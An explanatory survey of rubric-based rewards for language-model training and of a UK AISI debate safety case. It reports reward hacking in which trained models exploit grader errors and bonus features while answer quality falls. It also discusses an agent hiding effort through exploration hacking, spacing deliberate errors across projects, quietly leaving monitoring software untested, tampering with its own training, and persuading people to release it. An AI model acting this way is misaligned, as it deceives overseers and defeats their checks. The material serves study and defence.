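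The weighted score can be used directly as a training reward. Rubrics as Rewards, by Gunjal and colleagues, describes two ways to calculate it. With explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights. With implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole list and gives one overall score. Checklist feedback, from Viswanathan and colleagues, uses the same idea with a separate checklist for each user instruction.

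*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared explicit aggregation with several alternatives on seven benchmarks. One baseline used no reward and learned by imitating example answers released with the same rubric data. The paper's own method, ProRubric, groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. These are the results for the four-billion-parameter model.

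| Benchmark | Untrained | Imitation | Rubric reward | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 26.1 | 35.1 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 65.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| WritingBench | 49.2 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
| Creative-v3 (creative writing) | 27.9 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| Arena-Hard (dialogue) | 12.9 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 41.1 | 36.0 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
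| ResearchQA | 51.8 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Average | 39.2 | 45.0 | 45.6 | 46.9 |

Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the rubric reward raised its average score from 44.0 to 50.4. Most of the gain doesn't depend on the reward, because imitation alone raised the average to 49.9 with the same data and did better on HealthBench.

MedQA and GPQA questions have known answers, so grading them doesn't require a rubric. The rubric reward raised the GPQA score by 3.6 points, which suggests that the model got better at answering science questions. The MedQA score fell by 2.6 points while the HealthBench score rose by 5.8, so the model's answers to health questions met more criteria even as it did worse on medical exam questions. The researchers also found that its answers became worse by physicians' criteria that it hadn't trained on.

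The quality of the grader also affects the gains. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, its HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% and then fell. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the score reached 31.6% by the end of training and was still rising.

### What a proof of soundness would need

Nobody has proved soundness for any of these methods, meaning a limit on how often a bad answer can get a high score. Their developers instead report average scores on test questions. A proof wouldn't need difficult mathematics, but it would need three strong assumptions.

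The rubric has to be complete, meaning that an answer is acceptable exactly when it meets all m criteria. The grader has to be reliable for every answer, including one written to fool it, so that it passes an unmet criterion with probability at most ε and fails a met one with probability at most δ. The aggregator has to be sound. The simplest aggregator accepts an answer only if the grader passes every criterion.

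Soundness then follows in two lines. An unacceptable answer fails to meet at least one criterion, and it can be accepted only if the grader wrongly passes that one. So

Pr[an unacceptable answer passes] ≤ ε, and Pr[an acceptable answer passes] ≥ 1 − mδ.

With 20 criteria and a 1% error rate on each, a bad answer passes at most 1% of the time and a good answer passes at least 80% of the time.

The weighted average doesn't satisfy the condition on the aggregator. Suppose the warfarin rubric grows until its weights total 60 points, and an answer needs at least 90% to pass. An answer that never mentions the urgent check loses 5 points and passes with 92%, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Requiring every criterion fixes this, but then a good answer can fail for omitting something trivial. A mixed rule like the one for reports with a few critical claims would be a reasonable compromise.

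The measured error rates are averages over ordinary answers, so they don't show that a grader is reliable for every answer. For some narrow kinds of claim, a program can do better than a language model. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' filed data and checks the arithmetic with a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. For criteria that need human judgment, a debate could replace the grader. A worst-case guarantee like the one Li and colleagues prove would then limit the error on each criterion, provided Alice has an argument within the sensitivity limit.

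Debating each criterion wouldn't make the list complete, though. A doctor who read the warfarin answer would notice the sentence about leafy greens even though no criterion mentions it. Adding the criterion "The answer says nothing false or dangerous and leaves out nothing important" would make the list complete, but judging that criterion is about as hard as judging whether the whole answer is acceptable.

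## When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

The doctor's rubric for the man on warfarin had no criterion about leafy greens, so a false sentence about them didn't lower the answer's score. A gap like this does little harm if few answers contain the errors it lets through. But in one training run for *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model wrote about 154,000 answers and learned from the ones that scored best. With that much practice, a model tends to find the gaps and raise the measured reward without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

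To detect when answers get worse as rubric scores rise, researchers need a second measure of quality that the training doesn't reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models rate answers without seeing the rubric. Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge grade the answers every 20 training steps. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used physicians' criteria that were not part of training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased the training judge so that they could score the same answers with and without the bias.

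| Study | Trained model and domain | Training judge | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Rubric criteria met, 29.2% to 42.7% | Overall quality without a rubric, 4.91 to 3.89 out of 7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, health | Qwen3.5-27B, plus a bonus for self-praise | Reward including the bonus | HealthBench score, 42.8 to 36.1 |
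| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Training judge's score, to 72% | Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, from a peak of 31.2% to about 28% |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Qwen3-4B, medicine | Doubao-mini | HealthBench score, 26.6 to 32.1 | Score on the physicians' separate criteria, 54.1 to 26.0 |

The scales differ, so the sizes of these gaps aren't comparable. The second measure also comes from language models in every case.

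A bad answer can get a high score because the grader misjudges a criterion, because the rubric lacks a criterion or words one too loosely, or because the rule that combines the verdicts lets easy points make up for a serious failure.

### Grader errors

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they asked the three frontier models to check the criteria for which the grader had just started giving credit. On medical questions graded by GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of the new credit early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. It also rose in medicine for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

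GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% agreement with those models on medical verdicts became misleading once a model was learning which answers the grader would wrongly accept.

The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a lot. The rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some of the credit was still unearned, and a steady rate over one training run doesn't show how much unearned credit a more determined search would find.

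The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The grader gave credit when the answer contained only one of two things a criterion asked for, inferred something the answer never said, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. Having several graders vote may therefore remove fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

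A grader can also reward irrelevant features. Wang and colleagues added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. They tried four features on each of two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. On health questions, the self-praising model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus.

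How soon the hacking began depended on how common the feature was in good answers compared with bad ones early in training. Blessings were about as common in good health answers as in bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the ordinary reward discouraged it at first, and the hacking began only around step 460. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have concluded that the judge was safe.

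Developers can detect these onsets. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares answers from different points in training without being told about the bonus. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. In every run, this probability peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the three frontier models, while the training grader's score peaked at the end of the run. Developers can use either method to decide when to stop training, but neither makes the reward harder to exploit.

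Yang and colleagues tried to do that by dropping criteria at random. At each training step, their method removes roughly 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria and scores all 16 answers to a question on the rest. A model can then no longer count on the same trick to earn points every time.

Dropout helped most in science. Without it, the stronger judge's score for the eight-billion-parameter model fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. With dropout, the score fell only to about 53%. Dropout of 50% raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. For the smallest model, 50% dropout made no difference in medicine.

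Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked better than training to the end with dropout. The benefit of dropout may be limited because, as Yang and colleagues show mathematically, it favours the same answers on average as the full rubric does. It also adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. A trick that earns undeserved points still earns them in the training steps where the criterion it exploits isn't dropped.

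Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If three criteria repeat one requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant, treats them as one unit and removes them together about half the time. This raised the stronger judge's score further. Like ordinary dropout, it improves the average but gives no worst-case bound.

### Missing and loose criteria

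With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, most of the trained medical model's gains in rubric score were legitimate, but its answers still got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Because the same judges made both comparisons, a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

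On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight went to including something and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The smaller drop fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the questions were different too.

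A rubric can also include a criterion that is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubric writers without training a model. Each task supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that they don't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials and give no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric in which one criterion gave full marks for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An attacker that had read the rubric gave that answer and scored 100. An honest answer explaining why the documents couldn't settle the question scored 36.

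Qin and colleagues ran this attack on 150 tasks with rubrics from eleven models. A dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% of tasks with rubrics from the best model and 26% with rubrics from the worst. These rates depend heavily on the setup of the model that judges which answers are dishonest. Changing only that setup gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for one set of 45 attacks.

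They also tried rubrics based on an answer key that listed the permitted and forbidden claims. The attacker beat none of these rubrics on 45 especially hard tasks. This is encouraging, although 45 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. The main difficulty is that somebody had to work out beforehand what an honest answer could say.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to repair rubrics without such a key. An attacker writes an answer that gets full marks but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses at least one mark. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, while the revised one also checks the continent. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops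 early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

The rubrics were tested on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

The stopping rule shows only that one attacker ran out of successful attacks, and training may search much harder. A repair may also lower the bad answer's score only slightly. If a rubric has 19 equally weighted criteria and the repair adds a twentieth that catches the defect, the bad answer's score falls from 100% to 95%, which is still higher than most honest answers are likely to get.

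### How averaging rewards filler

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the criteria fixed and changed only the rule for combining the verdicts. With the usual weighted average, the medical model's answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question, including the one against burying an emergency referral.

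Judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 65.7% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. But both judges strongly preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro choosing the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 90.3%.

Under a weighted average, meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to the score, however hard it is to meet. If telling someone to go to hospital and reminding them to drink water have the same weight, they add the same amount, even though the first requires a correct medical judgment and the second requires almost none. A model can therefore raise its score faster by meeting the easy criteria.

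The researchers saw this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. They compared the weighted average with two other scoring rules that use identically worded criteria. One gives credit only for complete groups, and the other gives a single score for the whole list.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted average | Grouped criteria | Single score |
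|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted average, an answer can drop its most important advice, name one extra item and score about six points higher. Grouping removes the points for the extra item.

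To see why, let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i. Under a weighted average, a small increase in pᵢ raises the expected score in proportion to

(weight of criterion i) / (total weight),

whatever else the answer contains. With grouping, and assuming the criteria are independent, it raises the score in proportion to

(weight of the group) / (total weight) × (the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group).

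If a rubric averages 20 equally weighted criteria, meeting one more always adds 5 points out of 100. Suppose the criteria are instead sorted into four groups of five, and each group earns its 25 points only if all five are met. If the model has an independent 30% chance of meeting each of the other four criteria in a group, meeting the fifth adds an expected 0.2 points. If that chance is 90%, it adds 16.4. Grouping therefore gives almost no credit for scattered mentions and much more for finishing a part of the task.

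The same formula may explain why deleting the key advice lowers the score so little even with grouping. If the answer already fails another criterion in that group, it gets no credit for the group with or without the advice. Grouping seems to help mainly by keeping filler from raising the score, and much less by penalizing the omission of critical advice.

If the judge instead gives a single score, no criterion has a fixed weight, so the judge can mark an answer down for a dangerous test that no criterion mentions. But nobody can trace that score back to particular verdicts.

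These are the results after training. The physicians' score is the share of points an answer earns on the separate criteria.

| Training reward | HealthBench score | Physicians' score | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted average | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted average, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted average, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
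| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, single score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Weighted average, one criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, one criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

With the weighted average, the model lost 28.1 points on the physicians' criteria. Grouping recovered 8.9 of them, about a third, and the single score recovered 10.7, nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered only 1.1, so length alone wasn't the problem. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help either, presumably because the model could still collect the easy points.

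ProRubric goes further than plain grouping by rewriting each group as a short description and adding a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. In medicine, it did no better than having the judge give a single score on the original list. It helped more in science, where the weighted average lost 11.2 points on a similar measure. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of these points, while the simpler rules recovered at most 3.2.

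Most of the medical loss remained under every rule, so the combining rule can't be the whole explanation. The last two rows suggest that missing criteria also contributed. The added criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the ordinary average, adding it helped almost as much as grouping did, and adding it to ProRubric gave the best result in the table. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. The training judge also applied the criterion badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's "not met" verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52% of them unjustified.

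Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing criteria, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the average, and these results support both explanations. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did the scoring, agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with each other, except on complex answers. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a loss of only 8.2 points on the same criteria.

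Imitating example answers scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than any of these rewards. Other researchers had chosen each example from six attempts by rubric score, which optimizes for that score far less than 300 steps of training do.

Grouping also gives no worst-case bound, because the group scores are still added together. In one ProRubric example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The group about recognising an emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that never sends this person for urgent care can still score 75%.

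### Requiring every criterion or only most of them

The obvious way to stop easy points from making up for a fatal failure is to require every criterion. But graders make mistakes. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and the grader is right about each one 95% of the time, independently. A perfect answer then passes with probability

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If the rule requires only 14 of the 20 criteria, the grader would have to make seven mistakes to reject a perfect answer, which happens about one time in 30,000. But an answer that meets every criterion except the one about going to hospital passes 99.98% of the time.

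| Rule | Perfect answer passes | Answer with one fatal failure passes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 criteria | 36% | 1.9% | 20 |
| At least 14 of 20 | 99.997% | 99.98% | 2.9 |
| The critical one, by a majority of five verdicts, and at least 13 of the other 19 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity when the answer meets every criterion. It is 20 if all 20 criteria are necessary, and 20/7, or about 2.9, if overturning the verdict takes seven failures.

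In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, these numbers determine how many checks are needed. Suppose Alice claims that an answer meets all 20 criteria when it should fail. One random check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing her under the strict rule and at least a 7 in 20 chance under the lenient one. Catching her with 99% probability takes 90 checks under the strict rule and 11 under the lenient one.

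But under the lenient rule, an answer should fail only if it misses at least seven criteria. A low sensitivity means that a few grader errors can't change the result, but the rule tolerates six errors only because it also tolerates six real faults in the answer. The sensitivity therefore measures how easily we can check a verdict, not whether the rule describes an acceptable answer.

The mixed rule in the last row avoids most of the trade-off by using extra verdicts where a mistake matters most, provided those verdicts are independent.

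Strict rules also make training harder. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into a single pass-or-fail requirement, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets. The model learns by comparing answers within a set, so it learned nothing from those sets. It scored 33.5 on HealthBench, compared with 35.0 for ProRubric with several groups.

The table assumes that the grader is right 95% of the time on every answer. Training undermines this assumption because it rewards the model for finding answers that the grader misjudges. Suppose the model finds a phrasing that makes the grader wrongly pass the critical criterion 60% of the time. A majority of five verdicts then passes the fatally flawed answer 68% of the time, so the extra verdicts increase the error rate. Stronger graders, random dropout, adversarial repair and grouping have all raised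 average scores on test questions, but none limits the grader's error on every possible answer, as a worst-case bound would require.

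## A safety case for a research assistant trained by debate

Even if a debate protocol gave the right verdict on nearly every question, that wouldn't show that a whole research project would turn out well, because an AI carrying out the project makes thousands of decisions. In 2025, UK AISI worked through this problem by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Much of the evidence for it doesn't exist yet, and UK AISI identified what researchers would have to find.

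### The imagined deployment

An AI company uses a language model to help with its own research. One copy advises staff but can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in an offline datacentre. Staff send the agent a research question that doesn't involve value judgements. It runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

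The company trains the agent by debate and continues while the agent is in use. Each action becomes a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is the right next step, and the company regularly retrains the agent on the verdicts. The finished paper gets a stricter check, similar to the protocol in which Alice first hands over a complete output. The company trains a copy of the model for this check, and the copy debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The company uses the paper only if it passes all n debates.

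The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, so neither debater could gain much by changing strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

### What the first two claims assume

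The first claim fails if a model engages in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a strategy that would earn more reward so that training never reinforces it. For example, both debaters might know a strong objection to a certain kind of argument and never raise it. Their scores would then level off as if training had finished. UK AISI suggests training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. A very small drop in her reward would be some evidence against exploration hacking, but nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

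A commenter on UK AISI's post objected that such a guarantee would have to cover secrets that are arbitrarily hard to find by trial and error, such as a password the AI knows. The commenter thought solving this would be nearly as hard as the overall alignment problem. Debaters may also keep improving with more training, which makes it hard to know when they are good enough.

For the second claim, the sketch compares the agent with an ideal procedure that expands every argument and counter-argument and uses a simulated human to judge them all. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this procedure, which it won't do if obfuscated arguments win. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent that, but that protocol's soundness guarantee holds only on average over questions.

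The ideal procedure also has to find the truth. It could fail if the judges make systematic errors, or if a debater defines the same term differently in different sub-claims. Cross-examination guards against such shifts in meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

### A small error rate over a long project

If the agent gets each decision wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one error in a project with 1,000 decisions is

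1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The fourth claim, which allows for this, is that effective sabotage takes at least some number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent can't take that many in one project. The table shows what happens if Z is 5.

| Error rate per decision | At least one error in 1,000 decisions | At least five, if errors are independent | At least five, if the agent chooses where errors fall |
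|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 97% | up to 100% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 0.4% | up to 20% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | less than 1 in 10 million | up to 2% |

The last column matters because ε is an average. Over 100 projects, an error rate of 0.1% allows 100 errors. An agent that wanted to do harm could put five of them in each of 20 projects and behave perfectly in the other 80. UK AISI cautiously assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, but a calculation that treated the errors as independent would still not account for this kind of planning.

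### Low and high stakes

The idea of low stakes comes from *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to retrain the AI. The AI may do badly for a while on a new kind of question, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious.

Let L be the most that one decision can cost, D the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. If the training signal measures the value of each decision perfectly, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved AI, to the order of

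L × D × √T.

If L is 1 and D is 10, this is 1,000 after 10,000 decisions and 10,000 after a million, so the average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Christiano acknowledges that the supporting proof covers only a simple kind of learning problem, but he expects neural networks to behave similarly.

Debate verdicts aren't perfect, so UK AISI adds a second term, L × ε × T. The term grows in proportion to T, the number of decisions, and never averages out. It is tolerable only if L and ε are both small.

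In a high-stakes setting, a single decision might let the agent escape or release malicious code. L is then enormous, and retraining comes too late. Even if the developer reduced the error rate to 0.001%, and so the chance of an error in one project to 1%, there would almost certainly be an error somewhere in a thousand such projects.

UK AISI has some ideas for high-stakes settings, though it says it is far from confident in them. The developer could run debates on candidate actions before the agent carries any out, and generate many candidates to reduce the expected loss. This might restore the third claim but wouldn't fully restore the fourth, and it presumably works only if the method for choosing among candidates avoids the bad ones. To rule out exploration hacking, researchers may also need ways to find inputs that make a model misbehave, and the same methods could supply training examples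 that resemble real use. A more hopeful possibility is that human judges miss severe errors less often than minor ones.

Even the imagined deployment may not be low-stakes. A second commenter expected the debaters to persuade a person to let them out. A member of the UK AISI team agreed that the fourth claim is the weakest part of the sketch and added that the agent might tamper with its own continued training.

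### The choices that a correct verdict leaves open

Now suppose every verdict is right, and 2^400 of the 2^1000 possible 1,000-bit outputs are acceptable. A judge who answers only "acceptable" or "unacceptable" rules out all the others, but the agent can still pick any of the 2^400 acceptable outputs, which gives it 400 bits of choice. In general, if 2^k outputs are acceptable, the agent has k bits of choice.

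Most of these choices, such as the name of a variable, are harmless, but they can matter together. Suppose that each week the agent recommends one of two equally useful experiments, only one of which would test the company's monitoring software. If the agent chose at random, the chance that the software went untested for 20 weeks would be about one in a million (2^−20). An agent that always recommends the other experiment can leave the software untested indefinitely without ever getting a bad verdict, because either recommendation is acceptable.

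Christiano warned that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation can deteriorate in tiny steps that people don't understand. His bound assumes that the training signal counts the small loss from each decision. But both experiments get the same verdict, so retraining has nothing to correct. UK AISI acknowledges that debates about a finished paper might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* found that correct verdicts don't determine what else a debate transcript conveys.

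### A game that makes choices unpredictable

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. In its example, an AI gives sound advice about which experiments to prioritise but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that a judge comparing two answers would prefer the one that mentioned the oversight. The reply was that such comparisons don't help when the problem is too hard to explain to people, or when it appears only over many steps.

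Their remedy is to make the AI choose unpredictably among good outputs, so that its choices can't serve a hidden purpose. Rewarding variety directly doesn't achieve this, because an AI can create variety by renaming variables. In their game, Alice and Bob instead play as follows:

1. Bob secretly picks a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice produces an output.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't flag it, Alice wins.
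4. If the rule does flag it, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and isn't flagged.

The label need not relate to harm. Suppose there are four equally good outputs. Bob does best by flagging three at random. If Alice picks each output a quarter of the time, she wins at least a quarter of the time whatever Bob does. If she favours one output, Bob can flag all but one that she rarely picks, and she then wins less than a quarter of the time. So if Alice has unlimited computing power, she has to choose uniformly among the high-scoring outputs.

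Pfau and Irving start with the modest goal of making at least half of Alice's outputs good. They assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score, such as the same output with a subtle flaw removed. But this guarantees that at least half are good only if each bad output has its own good counterpart. A program with ten places where a flaw could be present or absent has 1,024 versions, only one of which has no flaws. If all the versions score equally well, a uniform choice picks the flawless one less than 0.1% of the time. If each place instead had 999 harmless variants for every harmful one, about 99% of versions would be flawless.

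Another objection in the comments was that the game could push a well-behaved Alice towards bad outputs. The reply distinguished two goals. The first is to stop her choices from repeatedly serving one hidden purpose, which may be enough when stakes are low. The second is to prevent bad outputs altogether, which needs a much stronger assumption.

Nobody can sample uniformly from 2^400 outputs, so Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to rules he can express in a short prompt. This could limit the game to meaningful differences, rather than differences in variable names. They haven't proved that this works for players with limited computing power and data, or that short prompts can describe every harmful pattern. Bob might also collude with Alice. They published no experiments, but proposed training a model to imitate code with security flaws, then checking whether playing the game brings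 the rate of flaws back to normal.

Language models may be bad at playing unpredictably. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a game in which one player should choose each of two options half the time. In one version, a model that reasoned before answering chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Even when told which probabilities to use, none of the models followed them reliably without a random-number tool. The tool helped greatly, but most models remained exploitable in the game. Foster didn't train the models to play, so the results don't show what training could achieve.

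### Would a stricter question close the gap?

The judge could reduce the AI's freedom by asking a stricter question, such as whether an output is the best acceptable one or the most ordinary one. But raising the standard removes few bits of choice. If the judge accepts only the best millionth of the 2^400 acceptable outputs, the AI loses about 20 bits and keeps 380. To remove all 400, the question has to single out one output, even among equally good ones.

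Complexity theorists have studied questions of this kind. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) introduced proofs in which the prover must show that a solution is the one canonical solution, such as the first in alphabetical order. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) gives the example of a central authority that chooses the parameters for an encryption system. The authority could choose valid parameters that it secretly knows how to break. If it must prove that its choice is canonical, it can't select parameters for that purpose.

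For some problems, checking this takes less computation than solving the problem. Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes roughly n² steps, but with a prover's help, a verifier can confirm the first such triple in about n^1.5. For a million numbers, that is about a billion steps instead of a trillion. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a very powerful prover can also handle any problem in NP over many rounds. For the hardest of these problems, however, they prove that a fixed number of rounds would be enough only if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed, meaning that complexity classes theorists believe to be distinct were in fact the same.

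The left-to-right procedure for choosing bits also singles out one output, the alphabetically first one the judge accepts, because it writes 0 whenever it can. If the judge would wrongly accept even one in a trillion strings of gibberish, that output will almost certainly be gibberish. Asking for the best output avoids this problem, but Bob can refute Alice's claim that hers is the best only if he finds a better one. Training for the highest score also encourages her to exploit the judge's mistakes.

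Asking for the most ordinary output puts less pressure on the judge. A commenter on *Unexploitable search* proposed training a model to continue the work as a person would, then penalising the AI for departing from that model's output. The reply was that this limits the AI to roughly human ability and requires people to keep supplying examples.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows a further problem. An AI that stays close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person won't necessarily stay close to the person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because it has seen limited data. If the AI always takes that action, the usual penalty, called KL divergence, is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, when measured against the imitation, but infinite when measured against the person. The paper also describes another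 form of imitation that would avoid the problem in theory.

Even a perfect test of whether a recommendation is ordinary wouldn't catch the agent that never recommends testing the monitoring software, because each recommendation it does make is ordinary. Someone would first have to think of asking whether the software had gone untested for too long, and the judge would then have to look at all 20 weeks together to answer.
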